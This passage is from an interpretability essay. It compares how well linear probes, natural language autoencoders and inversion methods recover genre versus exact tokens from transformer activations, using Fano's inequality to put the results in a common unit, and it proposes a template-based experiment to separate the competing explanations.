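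Readability also falls between layers. In the ordinary 12-layer transformer studied in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, the loss of a probe for the previous token rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. This means the probability the probe typically gave to the correct token fell from about 12% to 2% as the vector was becoming a prediction of the next token.

### What linear probes and squared error favour

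A linear probe works best when a property shifts activations in the same direction in every text. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain why transformers would have such directions. Like a linear probe, the output matrix and parts of the attention modules apply fixed weights to the residual stream. For a property to have the same effect through weights $w$ in every context, $w \cdot h$ must be the same for the activations $h$ in all of them, so those activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to $w$. Genre is a good candidate for a property with a consistent direction because many later predictions depend on it. But their theorem applies only to properties that are already linearly readable, so it can't show that genre is one of them.

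Saurez and colleagues also trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. In some runs this output network was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the model uses.

But linear directions can also distinguish specific members of a category. In 91.5% of attention heads in Llama 3 8B, the activation for a country's name was closer to activations for indirect descriptions of that country, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", than to those for descriptions of other countries. For cartoon characters, the figure was 86.0%.

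Limited training data may hurt probes for details more than probes for genre. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe for five genres has about 20,000 adjustable weights. A probe that predicts which of 32,000 tokens appeared has 131 million, and many of those tokens will be rare in its training set. A genre probe may have hundreds of examples of each label, while a probe for company names may have one or two.

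Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have a different bias, because their reward depends on how closely the activation can be rebuilt. If the genre moves an activation three times as far as a name does, in an unrelated direction, leaving out the genre adds nine times as much squared error. The reward therefore favours describing whatever changes the activation most, which is not always the broadest property. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions became less accurate about historical periods as training went on, and they less often mentioned a plausible technique for solving a mathematics problem. According to the paper, an NLA could also satisfy its objective by repeating the text word for word.

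### Where details are easier and genres harder

The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers every token from the model's weights and the activations at every position. The activations must therefore contain the details, which leaves open why other methods can't recover them. This result doesn't conflict with Fano's inequality, because the algorithm receives a new vector for each token and is not limited to 10 bits.

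The errors of a similar search are harder to explain by counting bits. An unusual name carries more bits than "the", yet *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* found that common function words caused most failures. The distance between candidates matters much more in this kind of search than how surprising the right one is.

Some genres are also hard to tell apart. Going from five equally likely genres to eight adds only 0.7 bits of uncertainty, so the number of genres is unlikely to explain much of the drop from 0.98 to 0.71 that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues found on web texts. Similarity between genres can have a much larger effect. In the two-genre example, if each token's evidence is ten times weaker, 100 tokens give an accuracy of only 59%, and it takes 10,000 to reach 99%.

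A label with few options can be hard to infer, even for a strong model that can read the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.8 was much less accurate at assigning bloggers to one of three age groups than at identifying which of nine native languages an essay's author had, even though specifying one of three options takes only 1.6 bits and one of nine takes 3.2. Age is presumably harder because a blog post may contain few clues to it, whereas a writer's first language can affect grammar and word choice throughout an essay.

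### Comparing a genre score with an exact-match rate

A genre score of 98% and an exact-match rate of 67% may look like evidence that genre is easier, but the two numbers measure different things. The genre probe makes one decision per text. An exact match requires every token to be right, so if a reader gets each token right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it recovers only

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$$

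of 20-token texts. The exact-match rate would be lower still for longer texts, though the reader was no worse at any token.

How good a reconstruction looks also depends on the measure. With its fastest settings, the search in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* recovered only 10% of Wikipedia prompts exactly, but the average similarity between the recovered characters and the originals was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. On general web text, the figures were 35% and 0.80.

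Fano's inequality offers a common unit. For equally likely options, an error rate of $P_e$ is possible only if the reader has extracted at least

$$\log_2 M - H_2(P_e) - P_e \log_2(M-1)$$

bits. The next table applies this to the topic scores from *Deep de Finetti* and to three invented results:

| Result | Bits in a complete answer | Minimum bits extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 98% correct on five genres | 2.3 | 2.1 |
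| 88.5% correct on 20 topics | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 74.2% correct on 100 topics | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 4% exact matches on 60-bit texts | 60 | 2.2 |
| 67% exact matches on 60-bit texts | 60 | 39 |

A reader that recovers the exact words of only one text in 25 must therefore extract as much information as one that names the genre 98% of the time. The probes for 100 topics also scored lower than those for 20, but reaching their score takes more information. These figures are rough because real genres and topics are not equally common and macro F1 differs from accuracy.

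Even when results are measured in bits, they are comparable only if the methods used the same information. The genre probe on Mistral-7B used one average vector per text, while exact inversion used the model's weights and a vector for every token.

### An experiment with one reader and one activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' comparison is close to fair because they used a single model to generate claims about themes, names and quotations from the same activation. But that model's output determined which claims were compared. A quotation might also have had millions of plausible alternatives, while a theme had only a few, and their test didn't separate the effect of this difference from the other explanations.

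A better experiment could use short documents made from templates, each one of eight kinds, such as a contract, a recipe or a news report. Each document would also mention one of eight goods, one of eight dates and one of eight companies, all chosen at random regardless of its kind. Each label then takes exactly 3 bits. The researchers would save one layer's activation at the final full stop and train the same type of linear probe for each label on the same number of examples.

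They could score each probe by its cross-entropy on new documents. Measured in bits, the difference

$$3 - \text{cross-entropy}$$

is, on average, a lower limit on how much information the activation contains about the label. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits has accounted for at least 2.5 of the 3 bits. If the kind of document were still easier to read than the company, the number of options could not be the reason. Changing one condition at a time would then test the explanations separately:

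| Change to the experiment | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Use 1,024 companies instead of 8 | Fewer alternatives: the probe names the company less often, even if it extracts more bits |
| Mention the company 4 or 16 times instead of once | Repetition: the company becomes almost as readable as the kind of document |
| End the document with "Signed on behalf of" | Prediction: the company becomes readable just before the model needs it |
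| Use a nonlinear probe with more examples | Limits of the reader: accuracy improves more for the company than for the kind of document |

The last mention of the company would have to stay at the same distance from the final token in every version. Otherwise, extra mentions might help only because one of them was closer to the activation. A second probe, trained only on the words near the end, would show how well each label can be predicted from those words alone. No published study appears to have combined these controls.
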